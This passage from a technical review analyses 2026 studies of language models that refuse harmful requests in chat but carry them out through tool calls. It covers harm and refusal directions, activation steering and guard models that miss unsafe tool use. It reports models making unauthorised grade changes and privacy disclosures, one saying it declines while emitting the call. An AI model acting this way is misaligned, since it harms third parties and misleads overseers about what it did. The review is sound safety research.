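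Even so, the cosines are so far below these ceilings (0.94 or more) that the two directions must differ. In most models, the difference grows towards the output, as the cosine declines as a share of its ceiling. In the two Qwen models, this share falls in the middle layers and then partly recovers, and in gpt-oss-20b it stays between 0.71 and 0.81. The early layers provide little evidence because even two estimates from the same setting disagree there, with ceilings of only 0.42 to 0.78. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore leave out the first 30% of each network.

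We would expect the difference to grow near the output if the directions partly encode the coming token. Suppose the state just before a refusal contains a vector $R$, the state before a helpful answer in prose contains $P$, and the state before a tool call contains $T$, and that these vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. If harmful requests lead to refusals and benign ones to help, the conversational direction is $R - P$ and the tool direction is $R - T$. Their dot product is 1 and each has length $\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine is 0.5 even if the model recognises harm in the same way in both settings. Reading the states at the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal easier to separate, would help rule out this explanation.

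### What a cosine of 0.22 would predict

A cosine of 0.22 suggests that the conversational direction should work poorly on Llama 3.1 8B's tool requests. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how poorly from the figures published by Rodríguez and colleagues, though the calculation is our own.

Assume that the states of harmful and benign requests each form a round cloud, with Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction. Let $s$ be the distance between the two groups' average projections, divided by the spread within a group. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the standard formula

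$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Llama 3.1 8B's tool direction had an AUROC of 0.892 on tool requests. Since $\Phi(1.24)$ is about 0.892, $s$ is about 1.24 × 1.41, or 1.75.

Now project the same states onto the conversational direction. The vector between the two averages lies along the tool direction, so its projection shrinks to 0.22 of its length. The noise stays the same, because a round cloud has the same spread from every angle. The new value of $s$ is 0.22 × 1.75 = 0.385, which gives

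$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.385}{1.41}\right) = \Phi(0.27) \approx 0.61.$$

The observed AUROC is 0.809, which corresponds to an $s$ of about 1.24, or 0.71 of the original value. Under these assumptions, the conversational direction therefore separates the tool requests about as well as a direction with a cosine of 0.71 would. The mismatch is even larger for the tool direction, which should reach an AUROC of only about 0.64 on conversational requests but reaches 0.923.

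The most likely problem is the assumption that the clouds are round, with equal variation in every direction. If it held, no direction could separate the tool requests better than the true difference between their averages, apart from estimation error. Yet in four of the eight models, the conversational direction separated them better than the tool setting's own direction did. In real models, a difference along a dimension with little variation can greatly lower the cosine while barely affecting the scores.

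The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account by weighting the comparison with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data, which records how much the states vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}.$$

The directions (5, 4) and (5, −4) have an ordinary cosine of (25 − 16)/41, or 0.22. If the variance along the first axis is four times that along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 16)/(100 + 16), or 0.72.

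Ying and colleagues compared the two measures on directions trained to detect properties such as whether a statement is true. A linear function of the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in transferred AUROC, while a linear function of the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% in every test. The Mahalanobis figure fell to 79% when they replaced the target task's trained direction with a difference in means, the kind of direction Rodríguez and colleagues use, so the Mahalanobis cosine would be less exact here.

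*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the weakness of the ordinary cosine to how few dimensions matter. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, the data effectively occupied fewer than 100, and the others could add noise that hid a real alignment. Random noise can't be the main cause in Llama 3.1 8B, because two estimates from the same setting had a cosine of 0.99. But consistent differences between the settings along dimensions with little variation would also hide a real alignment.

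So the cosine alone overstates how much usable information is lost when the model moves from prose to tool calls, though it is still useful evidence that the model's state differs between the two settings. Whether the model uses the remaining information is a separate question.

### Neurons behind the signal

Rodríguez and colleagues also asked which parts of the network produce the harm signal. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed output vector to the internal state, scaled by its activation, a number that depends on the input. The researchers measured how much each neuron in four late layers adds along a harm direction computed from both settings together, and took the difference between harmful and benign requests.

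Suppose a neuron's output vector has a projection of 0.5 onto this direction. In conversation, the neuron's average activation is 3 for harmful requests and 1 for benign ones, so it contributes (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 to the difference between harmful and benign requests along the direction. In the tool setting, the averages are 1.2 and 1, so it contributes (1.2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.1. The direction and the output vector are the same in both settings, so the change must come from the activations.

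Rodríguez and colleagues compared the profile of contributions from all these neurons between settings using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. The correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45 across the eight models. Within one setting, profiles from separate halves of the requests correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, except in gpt-oss-20b, where the figure was 0.72. Much of the contribution therefore comes from different neurons in the two settings, at least in these layers.

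To test this causally, the researchers picked the neurons whose contributions were most specific to each setting. They fixed those neurons at their average activation on benign requests and measured how far the final-layer projections fell for harmful requests not used in the selection. They compared this drop with the drop from fixing the other setting's neurons, or random neurons with contributions of similar size.

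In all seven dense models (every model except gpt-oss-20b), fixing a setting's own neurons lowered its harm signal more than fixing the other setting's neurons, as long as each set had at least 800 neurons. With 8,000 neurons, the average advantage was 0.31 to 1.58 standard deviations in the tool setting and 0.73 to 2.48 in conversation. But in Qwen3 8B, the advantage held in both settings at once for only half of the requests, compared with 74% to 89% in the other six models.

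The way the neurons were selected makes this outcome likely, because holding fixed the neurons that add more to the harm signal in tool use than in conversation will usually reduce the signal more in tool use. Two settings could share most of their neurons and still differ strongly at the extremes. The test does show that the difference persists on new requests and through to the final layer. But it measures the harm signal, not refusals, so we don't know whether holding the tool-specific neurons fixed would make the model call `change_grade` more often.

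The result didn't extend consistently to attention heads, the separate units within an attention update. The dense models provided 28 comparisons, with 4 or 16 heads selected per setting. In eight of them, fixing the other setting's heads had a larger effect than fixing the setting's own, and in six, random heads did better than the selected ones. Other heads can compensate when a few stop working normally, so this isn't firm evidence that the heads are shared, but it counts against two complete and separate pathways for prose and tool calls.

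Gpt-oss-20b fits the neuron analysis poorly. In conversation, fixing its tool-specific neurons usually lowered the harm signal more than fixing its conversation-specific ones. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute this to its mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Another reason may be that the model begins its output with reasoning, so its decision token comes well before it chooses between refusing and calling a tool.

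### A higher threshold for refusing tool calls

If the harm signal persists in tool use, something else must explain the drop in refusals. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the chance of refusal against the projection onto the harm direction, and defined the threshold as the projection at which a model refuses half the time. Suppose three harmful requests have projections of 2, 4 and 6 in both settings. With a threshold of 1 in conversation, the model refuses all three. With a threshold of 5 in tool use, it refuses only the last and carries out the other two, although their harm signals are as strong as in conversation.

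The models studied had a higher threshold for refusing in tool use than in conversation. Refusal in tool use was close to a step function of the projection, rare below a certain value and common above it. In conversation, the models refused often at almost any projection. The gap in refusal rates between the two settings was therefore widest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of requests with the weakest harm signal. It was smaller for the third with the strongest signal, though it narrowed least in Llama 3.1 8B, which seldom refused in tool use at all. Refusals were also less robust to perturbation in tool use than in conversation.

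This is the study's main evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing, and it fits the behaviour well. A student's request for an unapproved grade change is milder than an order for a forged passport, so it would be among the first requests the model accepted if its threshold for refusing were higher.

The conversational thresholds are imprecise, though. In five of the eight models, the threshold lies below every harmful request in the data, so the researchers could only establish that it is low. The models also often refused benign tasks in conversation, so the flat curve may include refusals unrelated to harm, which would make the conversational threshold look lower than it is.

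The comparison also treats equal projections as equal recognition of harm. The two settings' own harm directions have a cosine of 0.22, so a single direction used for both can't match each one closely, and the same projection could represent something different in each setting. At the decision token, the harm direction was also nearly parallel to the refusal direction in most of these models, so the projection may already contain part of the decision it is supposed to explain.

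Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the refusal gap comes from a change in how perceived harm leads to refusal, not from a drop in perceived harm. But in the dense models, 81% to 100% of requests had a lower harm projection in the tool setting than in conversation. They discount this shift because it was no larger than the shift along random directions. Any later computation that depends on the projection still receives a lower value, so some of the lost refusals could come from the lower projection and others from the higher threshold for refusal. The shift that Pan and colleagues found between plain-text and JSON tool definitions could contribute to the lower projection.

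Writing out its reasoning before acting might help a model close some of the gap, since it would have another chance to act on the harm it has recognised. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off reasoning modes where they could, so their results don't cover this. The results also don't show which stage of training produces the higher threshold.

### A check with private information

These results all come from one benchmark of openly malicious tasks. As a check, Rodríguez and colleagues built 250 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset about disclosing personal information. The system prompt allows the model to carry out the user's task but forbids sharing third parties' private information with unauthorised recipients. In a university scenario, the improper request might be to email a student's medical details to a classmate, and the benign one to send the same classmate a routine update. Both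 requests use the same tool, so the harm depends entirely on the content of the message.

| Model | Refused in conversation (%) | Refused in tool use (%) | Cosine between harm directions | AUROC in tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.4 | 0.0 | 0.32 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4 | 22.0 | 0.19 | 0.965 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 67.6 | 22.0 | 0.43 | 0.996 |
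| Gemma 4 12B | 56.4 | 48.4 | 0.65 | 0.982 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.0 | 29.6 | 0.43 | 0.966 |

Qwen3 8B refused none of the improper requests in tool use, yet its internal states separated them perfectly from the benign ones. This separation may not reflect recognition of harm, because the benign requests state explicitly that the update contains no private or confidential information, and a direction could reach a very high AUROC by detecting that phrase. The AUROCs also come from directions fitted in the tool setting, so they don't test transfer from conversation. The result does show that the model had enough information to tell the requests apart, along with an explicit rule against disclosure, and still made the calls. *SEAM* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents often completed a harmful action after opening the page that revealed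 the harm.

For the privacy scenarios, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.8 across the eight models between the cosine of the two harm directions and the drop in refusals. Models with more similar directions tended to lose fewer refusals. On AgentHarm, the correlation is close to zero. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both have a cosine of 0.22 there, but Gemma's refusals fell by 27 points and Llama's by 84. With only eight models, the privacy correlation could be a coincidence of which families were sampled, particularly as the two Gemma models have both the highest cosines and two of the three smallest drops.

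## Restoring the conversational refusal signal during tool selection

If models make harmful tool calls partly because their harm signal is weaker in the tool setting, raising the signal to its conversational level should restore some refusals. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open-weight models. In four of them, the change prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

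### Rules that read the arguments

The 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears as a matched triple: a chat version without tools, a normal version with the field's five tools, and a "stress" version with the same tools and jailbreak-style pressure. The system prompt is neutral, safety-reinforced or tool-encouraging, as in the GAP benchmark. Half of the requests are harmful, which gives 384 harmful triples.

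A run is unsafe if a call breaks any of 20 rules, one for each tool. The rules are short programs that inspect only the function's name and arguments. In one run, the user asked for a patient's full record without submitting an access request. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it couldn't do this, and in the same turn emitted a call equivalent to this one:

```json
{"name": "retrieve_patient_record",
 "arguments": {"patient_id": "12345", "include_phi": true}}
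```

PHI stands for protected health information, and the violation is in that one true-or-false argument. Other rules check for missing authorisation. Suppose the education tool `change_grade` requires a field called `approval_ticket`. The student's call is unsafe if the model leaves this field empty or writes "skip_approval", even though all the other arguments match those in an approved correction.

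The rules wrongly flag only 1.4% to 3.4% of each model's benign runs with tools. They could miss violations, though. An invented ticket number would apparently pass, because the rule looks for missing values and for values that explicitly mention a bypass. The rules also don't check whether a call would work. The user never gave Gemma a patient number, so a real system might have returned nothing or another patient's record.

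Fixed rules work well for tools with a field that shows how to classify the call. Lumen-bench's tools are general-purpose, and mechanical checks excluded only 969 of the 17,791 runs that included a tool call, so Bonás and colleagues needed a language model to judge the rest.

### Conditioned divergence

The main behavioural measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose matched tool run is unsafe:

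$$D = \frac{\text{refused in chat and unsafe with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}.$$

Qwen3 14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat and made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those, so its divergence is 52%. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns split the normal divergence by system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools | Divergence: normal | Divergence: stress | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
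|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 66 | 63 | 39 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 23 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 18 |

The safety-reinforced prompt lowered divergence in all five models and nearly eliminated it in Gemma, but left it at 39% in Qwen. Jailbreak-style pressure raised divergence by 14 points in Qwen and 6 in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other models.

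Command R's 10% is limited evidence of safety because the model called tools less often even on benign requests (40%, against 83% for Llama). It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Llama's rank in the table is uncertain. Its unsafe rate is 29% there but 45% to 61% in the unmodified baseline runs for the later experiments. The other models' rates differ by less than nine points between the table and their baselines. In the patching experiment, Llama's baseline is higher than Qwen's.

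Both models were still less likely to make unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls on about 67 of the 292 requests it had refused (23%) and 44 of the 92 it hadn't (48%). For Qwen, the figures are 52% and 62%. Some of this difference may come from the system prompts, since safety instructions could both encourage refusals in chat and discourage unsafe calls.

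Conditioned divergence can reflect changes in wording as well as the effect of tools. The tool versions name tools that the chat versions never mention. In one tool version, the user asks whether "the client profile tool" can help them "quietly see sensitive client details". Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone.

Some chat refusals may also occur because the model can't do the task. One chat request asks the model to pull a student's academic history and email it to the user, which a model without tools can't do. Llama answered, "I can't fulfill that request." The published definition of refusal covers any response that declines, so it would include one that declined for lack of access. The benign requests wouldn't reveal this problem if they mostly ask for things a chatbot can supply, like the published example about asthma guidelines.

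### A weaker signal, a turned one, or both

For each model, Gupta and colleagues computed a harm direction, which they call the refusal direction, from the chat prompts at the decision token. Its cosine with a strict refusal direction was 0.69 to 0.86. The table compares harmful requests in chat and in the normal tool version. The t value is the average drop in projection divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

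| Model | Drop in projection with tools | t | AUROC for unsafe calls | Cosine between chat and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 66.8 | 5.6 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2,902 | 4.0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Command R 7B | 26.4 | 9.7 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

The signal weakened along a similar direction in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma 3. In Command R it weakened and the direction changed, while in Llama the direction changed but the signal didn't clearly weaken. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar cosine (0.26) for the same Llama model on other requests, and most of the shift in representation was already present once tools were visible. The two Gemma 4 models they tested had cosines of 0.22 and 0.25, so Gemma 3's high value doesn't extend to them.

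The drops are smaller than the t values might suggest. The average gap between harmful and benign chat requests is about 7 in Mistral and 18,500 in Gemma, so the signal fell by roughly a fifth of the gap in Mistral and a sixth in Gemma. On average, harmful requests with tools still lay much closer to harmful chat requests than to benign ones.

A low projection predicted an unsafe call in every model. But on harmful requests, 73% to 100% of each model's calls were unsafe in the main runs, so a score that predicted only whether the model would call any tool would do nearly as well. Being able to read a signal also doesn't guarantee that changing it will control the model's actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could easily decode from a model's reasoning tokens how settled its choice of action was. But adding an action's direction to those tokens produced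 the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction.

### Putting the conversational value back

To test whether the weaker signal causes unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues took 300 harmful requests per model and patched the projection in each tool run to its value in the matched chat run. The counts below are reconstructed from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

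| Model | Unsafe before patch | Reverted | By making no call | By a safe call | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 150 | 36 | 22 | 14 | 114 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 19 | 13 | 6 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 183 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 160 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39 | 35 | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| Command R 7B | 35 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 23 |

In Qwen, 24% of the unsafe calls reverted. The patched model still made 128 calls on these requests, and 114 of them (89%) were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues cite such figures as evidence that the patch does little to make calls safer. But the 89% is down from 100%, because every one of these requests had led to an unsafe call before the patch. For the same reason, it can't be compared with the share of unsafe calls over all harmful requests. The counts also exclude requests that hadn't led to an unsafe call before the patch, so they omit any unsafe calls the patch introduced.

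Restoring the signal might do so little for several reasons. The patch moves most states only a short way, and Llama's average projection had hardly fallen, so there was little to restore. Rodríguez and colleagues also found a higher threshold for refusing in tool use, which a signal restored to its conversational level could still fail to reach. Finally, one direction may carry only part of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a direction derived from safety refusals left models refusing about 30% to 50% of some other requests, such as incomplete or unsupported ones.

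Gemma looks like an exception because 90% of its unsafe calls reverted, but in 34 of the 35 cases it just made no call. That may be the right outcome, since most harmful requests deserve no call. But the patching experiment used only harmful requests, so it didn't test whether the same change would also stop legitimate calls, which would make it a poor safeguard.

An edit at the decision token can change whether the model begins a tool call. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used pairs of coding requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", made Qwen3-8B answer in prose instead of calling a tool. Copying the state at the last input position from the "write" version into the "discuss" version, at one layer, made the model open a call in every held-out pair. The argument `include_phi` comes many tokens later, after the model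 has processed the text it has already written.

### Why strong steering also stops legitimate calls

Steering adds the same amount of the harm direction to every request, harmful or benign, so it can be tested for side effects. The table shows rates in per cent, without steering and at selected strengths. The strengths are in each model's own units.

| Model and strength | Harmful: unsafe call | Harmful: unsafe share of calls | Benign: any call | Benign: refused |
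|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, 450 | 54 → 24 | 88 → 76 | 66 → 48 | 0 → 8 |
| Mistral 7B, 5 | 27 → 17 | 70 → 56 | 51 → 52 | 3 → 3 |
| Mistral 7B, 11 | 27 → 1 | 70 → 25 | 51 → 5 | 3 → 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 9 | 52 → 36 | 67 → 73 | 93 → 71 | 3 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 20 | 52 → 2 | 67 → 80 | 93 → 12 | 3 → 41 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 12,162 | 12 → 4 | 77 → 78 | 39 → 7 | 22 → 14 |
| Command R 7B, 49 | 12 → 4 | 96 → 88 | 42 → 40 | 3 → 18 |

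Mild steering helped in some models. Mistral made over a third fewer unsafe calls with no loss of benign tool use, and Command R made two thirds fewer, though it refused more benign requests. When steering was strong enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls, Mistral and Llama also made about 90% fewer benign calls. In every model, more than a third of the outputs became repetitive or unreadable at the next strength tested above the highest in the table.

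A simple example shows why raising the projection can stop benign tool calls along with harmful ones. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever the projection is below 5. Four harmful requests have projections of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and three benign ones have 1, 2 and 3. The model calls a tool for all three benign requests and for the harmful requests at 2 and 4, whose projections are closest to the benign ones. Adding 3 to every projection stops both harmful calls, but it also stops two of the three benign calls by moving their projections to 5 and 6.

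Refusals don't account for all the lost calls. At strength 11, Mistral's benign calls fell by 46 points while its refusals of benign requests rose by only five. In Gemma, benign calls fell by 32 points and refusals fell too. These models seem mostly to have answered in prose without refusing, as they might if someone had subtracted a tool-call direction. That could also explain Gemma's 90% reversion rate under patching.

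Losing legitimate tool calls can make models perform worse on harmless tasks. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), steering suppressed tool calls on such tasks in all five models tested. Performance consistently fell on tasks about time and on working out what a user wants, but not on mathematics.

### Whether the model acts, and how safely

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly governs whether a model acts and has less influence on how safely it acts. The steering results support this for Llama and Gemma, where the unsafe share of calls didn't fall. For Mistral at strength 5, however, it fell from 70% to 56%. The unsafe share is also hard to interpret because steering changes which requests lead to a call. If steering stops calls on the mildest requests but not the worst, the share can rise even though no individual call has become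 more harmful.

A more serious doubt is about how Gupta and colleagues chose the directions. They took them from the layer where the harmful and benign averages were furthest apart. This method probably favours late layers, because internal states tend to grow in size through the network, and all five chosen layers lie at 81% to 84% of the model's depth. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the network in their study of chat refusal, because a direction there may just control output words such as the "I" in "I cannot". A direction that acts on the first output token would affect whether a call begins more than it would affect the call's arguments, so the main conclusion could partly reflect the choice of layer.

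Arditi and colleagues also required that removing a direction barely change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. They measured the change with the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities before and after removal. With two equally likely tokens, a change to 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.09, just under their limit of 0.1. A change to 0.99 and 0.01 gives 1.61.

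Gupta and colleagues ran this check on their own directions, and only Command R's passed, with a score of 0.04. Mistral's scored 0.25, Llama's 0.28, Qwen's 1.59 and Gemma's 11.34. Qwen and Llama had passing directions at other layers, while Mistral and Gemma had none in the range searched. None of the five directions meets the depth limit.

Removing the direction made three models refuse harmful chat requests less often and two refuse them more often. If the direction carried refusal, refusals should have fallen in all five. The refusal rate fell from 68% to 33% in Command R, from 49% to 33% in Mistral and from 71% to 59% in Llama, but rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Removing a random direction changed the rate by at most two percentage points, so the rises aren't a general effect of removing a direction.

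One possible explanation is that removal sets the projection to zero, which could be higher than its usual value for harmful requests. To deal with such an offset, Gupta and colleagues also took out the part of the direction that lay along the model's average state. Removing what was left still raised Qwen's refusals to 95%, so an offset is unlikely to be the whole story. (Gemma's 100% comes from this adjusted version, because removing the original direction produced mostly unusable text.)

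Removing the direction from Qwen reduced its unsafe tool calls from 46% to 24% of harmful requests, and adding a large amount of it reduced them from 54% to 24%. If the direction were a refusal signal, removing it should have increased unsafe calls. Both changes may instead disrupt the state that leads to a tool call. The evidence that this direction is a refusal signal in Qwen is therefore weak, even though Qwen provides the clearest example of divergence.

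Intervening at a different layer might give more coherent results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing a harm direction at half the depth of a Qwen model reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to zero. In a Llama model, removing it at 41% of the depth reduced them from 90% to 47.5%. These results are from chat, so repeating the tool experiments at such layers would show whether the effect on the arguments is still so limited.

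On harmless tasks, at least, an edit can correct one part of a tool call and leave the rest wrong. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*, had Qwen3.5-27B choose the cheapest option that a set of permissions or a timetable allowed. For each case, they trained a vector at a late layer to make the model choose as if a different condition applied. The model then made the intended choice in 119 of 128 cases, up from 35, but the whole call was correct in only 68. When asked directly whether an option was allowed, the model gave the same answers as before.

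The side effects may depend on how researchers find the direction. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, derived theirs from unsafe tool calls by sampling four responses to each of a set of Lumen-bench requests and giving more weight to the internal states preceding more unsafe responses. They then chose a steering strength that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by at most five points. For Llama 3.1 70B, they estimated the direction in the 8B model and converted it with a linear map fitted on benign inputs. Subtracting it cut unsafe responses from 48% to 13% on new scenarios, without changing accuracy on 914 ordinary tool tasks.

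That is a much better trade-off than Gupta and colleagues found for the same model. It also came from an even later layer, near the end of the network, so a late layer alone doesn't explain the heavy losses of benign calls. But the studies use different requests and scoring, and the improvement depends on the judge. With other judges, the reduction for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 12 to 39 points.

The ordinary tasks in *PRISM* also come from a general function-calling benchmark, while the harmful ones are workplace requests. Bonás and colleagues chose the steering strength partly by how much it reduced calls that change something, harmful or not. A direction that reduced all workplace actions could therefore pass. A fairer test would give the steered model legitimate versions of the same requests, such as filtering applicants by qualifications, and check whether it still makes the call.

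## Unsafe tool calls that contain no harmful words

In most of the experiments so far, the request itself shows that the action would be harmful. The student admits that the lecturer hasn't approved the new grade, and AgentHarm's user asks for a forged passport. But suppose a lecturer asks the university's assistant to check whether a recorded grade matches the marked exam. The assistant finds a mistake and corrects it with `change_grade`, using the right student, course and grade. Nothing in the request or the call looks harmful, but the call is still a violation because the lecturer asked only for a check.

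Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, distinguish two kinds of evidence that an agent has acted unsafely. Harmful content is visible in a message, such as a request for help with a weapon. Unsafe tool use depends on how a call relates to its context, including what the user authorised, where the instruction came from and how the schema describes the tool. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays the right vendor the right amount. The payment is unsafe because the user had authorised only a review. One trajectory (the full record of an agent's messages, calls and results) can contain both kinds.

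The tests covered three guard models, which are separate models that read a conversation or trajectory and label it safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-4B and LlamaGuard3-8B were trained to moderate chat, so their results show how far a concept of harm learned from prose extends to tool calls. The third, AgentDoG-4B, comes from *AgentDoG* (2026) and was built for agent trajectories.

### Pairs that differ only in a tool's definition

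To isolate unsafe tool use, Jiao and Anderson needed pairs of trajectories, one safe and one unsafe, with exactly the same words in the messages and the call. They found such pairs in the *TraceSafe* benchmark. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built it by editing successful runs by tool-using models, introducing one of 12 kinds of risk into each. Four kinds of edit change only a tool's schema. Jiao and Anderson used the two that only remove information, with 90 pairs of each. "Missing type hint" deletes the types of a tool's arguments. "Ambiguous argument" either strips units or formats from the arguments' descriptions, or abbreviates the arguments' names and deletes the descriptions.

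In one pair, a user gives the agent a username and password so that it can post a summary on Twitter, and the agent calls `authenticate_twitter`. In the safe version, the tool's schema lists `username` and `password` and describes each. In the unsafe version, it lists only `u` and `p`, with no indication of which field takes the password. The eight messages, the other 31 schemas and the final call are identical, character for character, in both versions.

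"Unsafe" has a narrow meaning here. Chen and colleagues classify both edits as hallucination, because a model might wrongly assume euros instead of dollars when it sees no currency unit. But the call in each pair is copied unchanged from a successful run and was not rerun with the edited schema, so the password presumably still goes into the right field. The pairs therefore test whether a model detects that a call relies on an inadequate definition, but they don't test the invoice case, where the definition is clear and the authorisation is missing.

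For harmful content, Jiao and Anderson took 258 pairs from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated conversations between users and agents. The two texts in each pair share a scenario and tools, but the agent behaves safely in one and produces harmful content in the other. For example, when asked how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, one agent declines and the other explains how. These pairs are less tightly controlled because the two texts share only part of their wording.

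### What the guards' outputs miss

Jiao and Anderson measured rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe member gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5. A guard's score is its logit (the raw output before conversion to a probability) for the answer "unsafe" minus its logit for "safe".

Rank accuracy can be perfect even when a guard based on the scores would be useless in practice. Suppose three pairs have scores of 5.1 and 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0, and 0.1 and 0.0, with the unsafe member first. Rank accuracy is 1 because the unsafe member scores higher in every pair. The AUROC, which compares every unsafe member with every safe one, is 6/9, or 0.67, and no single threshold separates the two groups. Rank accuracy is the right measure of whether the schema edit has a consistent effect, because the members of each pair differ only in that edit.

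The outputs of all three guards ranked the harmful-content pairs with an accuracy above 0.7, but ranked the tool-use pairs at or below chance. Jiao and Anderson then computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer from the state at the last token of the trajectory, and tested it on held-out pairs. At the best layers, this internal readout ranked the tool-use pairs with an accuracy of up to 0.94 in the guards and 0.98 in the general-purpose models. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

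A direction could score this well by detecting a damaged schema anywhere in the input. To test for this, the researchers moved the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls, matched to the called tool in schema length and position in the list. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked the unsafe version above the original with an accuracy of 0.981, but ranked the control above the original with an accuracy of 0.544, close to chance. It ranked the unsafe version above the control with an accuracy of 0.956. So the model's state reflects a relation between the call and the definition of the tool being called, even though the two can be far apart in the input.

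The control doesn't show that the model represents this relation as dangerous. When a model processes a call, it probably draws more on the called tool's definition than on the others, so any consistent change to that definition might shift its state. A harmless edit to the same definition, such as rewording a description without losing information, would test this. The pairs with abbreviated names may also contain a simpler cue. If the unchanged call still labels its arguments `username` and `password`, those labels no longer match the schema's `u` and `p`, and the direction may detect this formal error, much like the probes for incorrect calls that Yeats and colleagues trained.

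Jiao and Anderson conclude that the distinction exists inside the guards but is weakened at the output. However, the poor outputs of a guard trained to find harmful messages may simply reflect a definition of safety that doesn't cover a missing type hint. The wording of the question also affects the results. Chen and colleagues found that many general-purpose models detected risks much better when they had to choose between "benign" and four named kinds of risk. With these categories, Qwen3-14B flagged 83% of unsafe trajectories and 16% of benign ones.

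A guard could score below chance if it reacts to sensitive words. Deleting the description of a password field removes the word "password" from the schema, which could make the unsafe version look milder. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the error analysis in *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard to check individual calls. The analysis finds that the model can give too much weight to sensitive tool names and suspicious context, and too little to authorisation and what the agent did.

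### Two directions with little in common

If harmful content and unsafe tool use shared one internal safety signal, a guard that used it correctly could detect both. Jiao and Anderson therefore compared the directions for the two risks in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between them was near zero through most layers. Noise can't explain this, because directions computed on separate halves of the same risk's pairs had cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, around 50 times the typical value for random directions. In all three guards, each direction also ranked the other risk's pairs less accurately than its own.

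The two directions are stable and clearly differ, but the difference may not be between two kinds of harm. One direction comes from deleting a few words in a schema, and the other from comparing different answers in different conversations. If the first direction mostly encodes missing text, it would be nearly orthogonal to almost any direction for harmful content, whether or not the model has a single safety signal.

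Jiao and Anderson tried to rule out the effect of differences between the benchmarks by testing within one of them, ATBench. They used 250 trajectories in which the danger came through a tool, 69 with openly harmful content, and 503 benign ones. They first removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from benign ones, because that shared direction could let a readout for one risk transfer to the other. Each readout then had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the risk it was built for and only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

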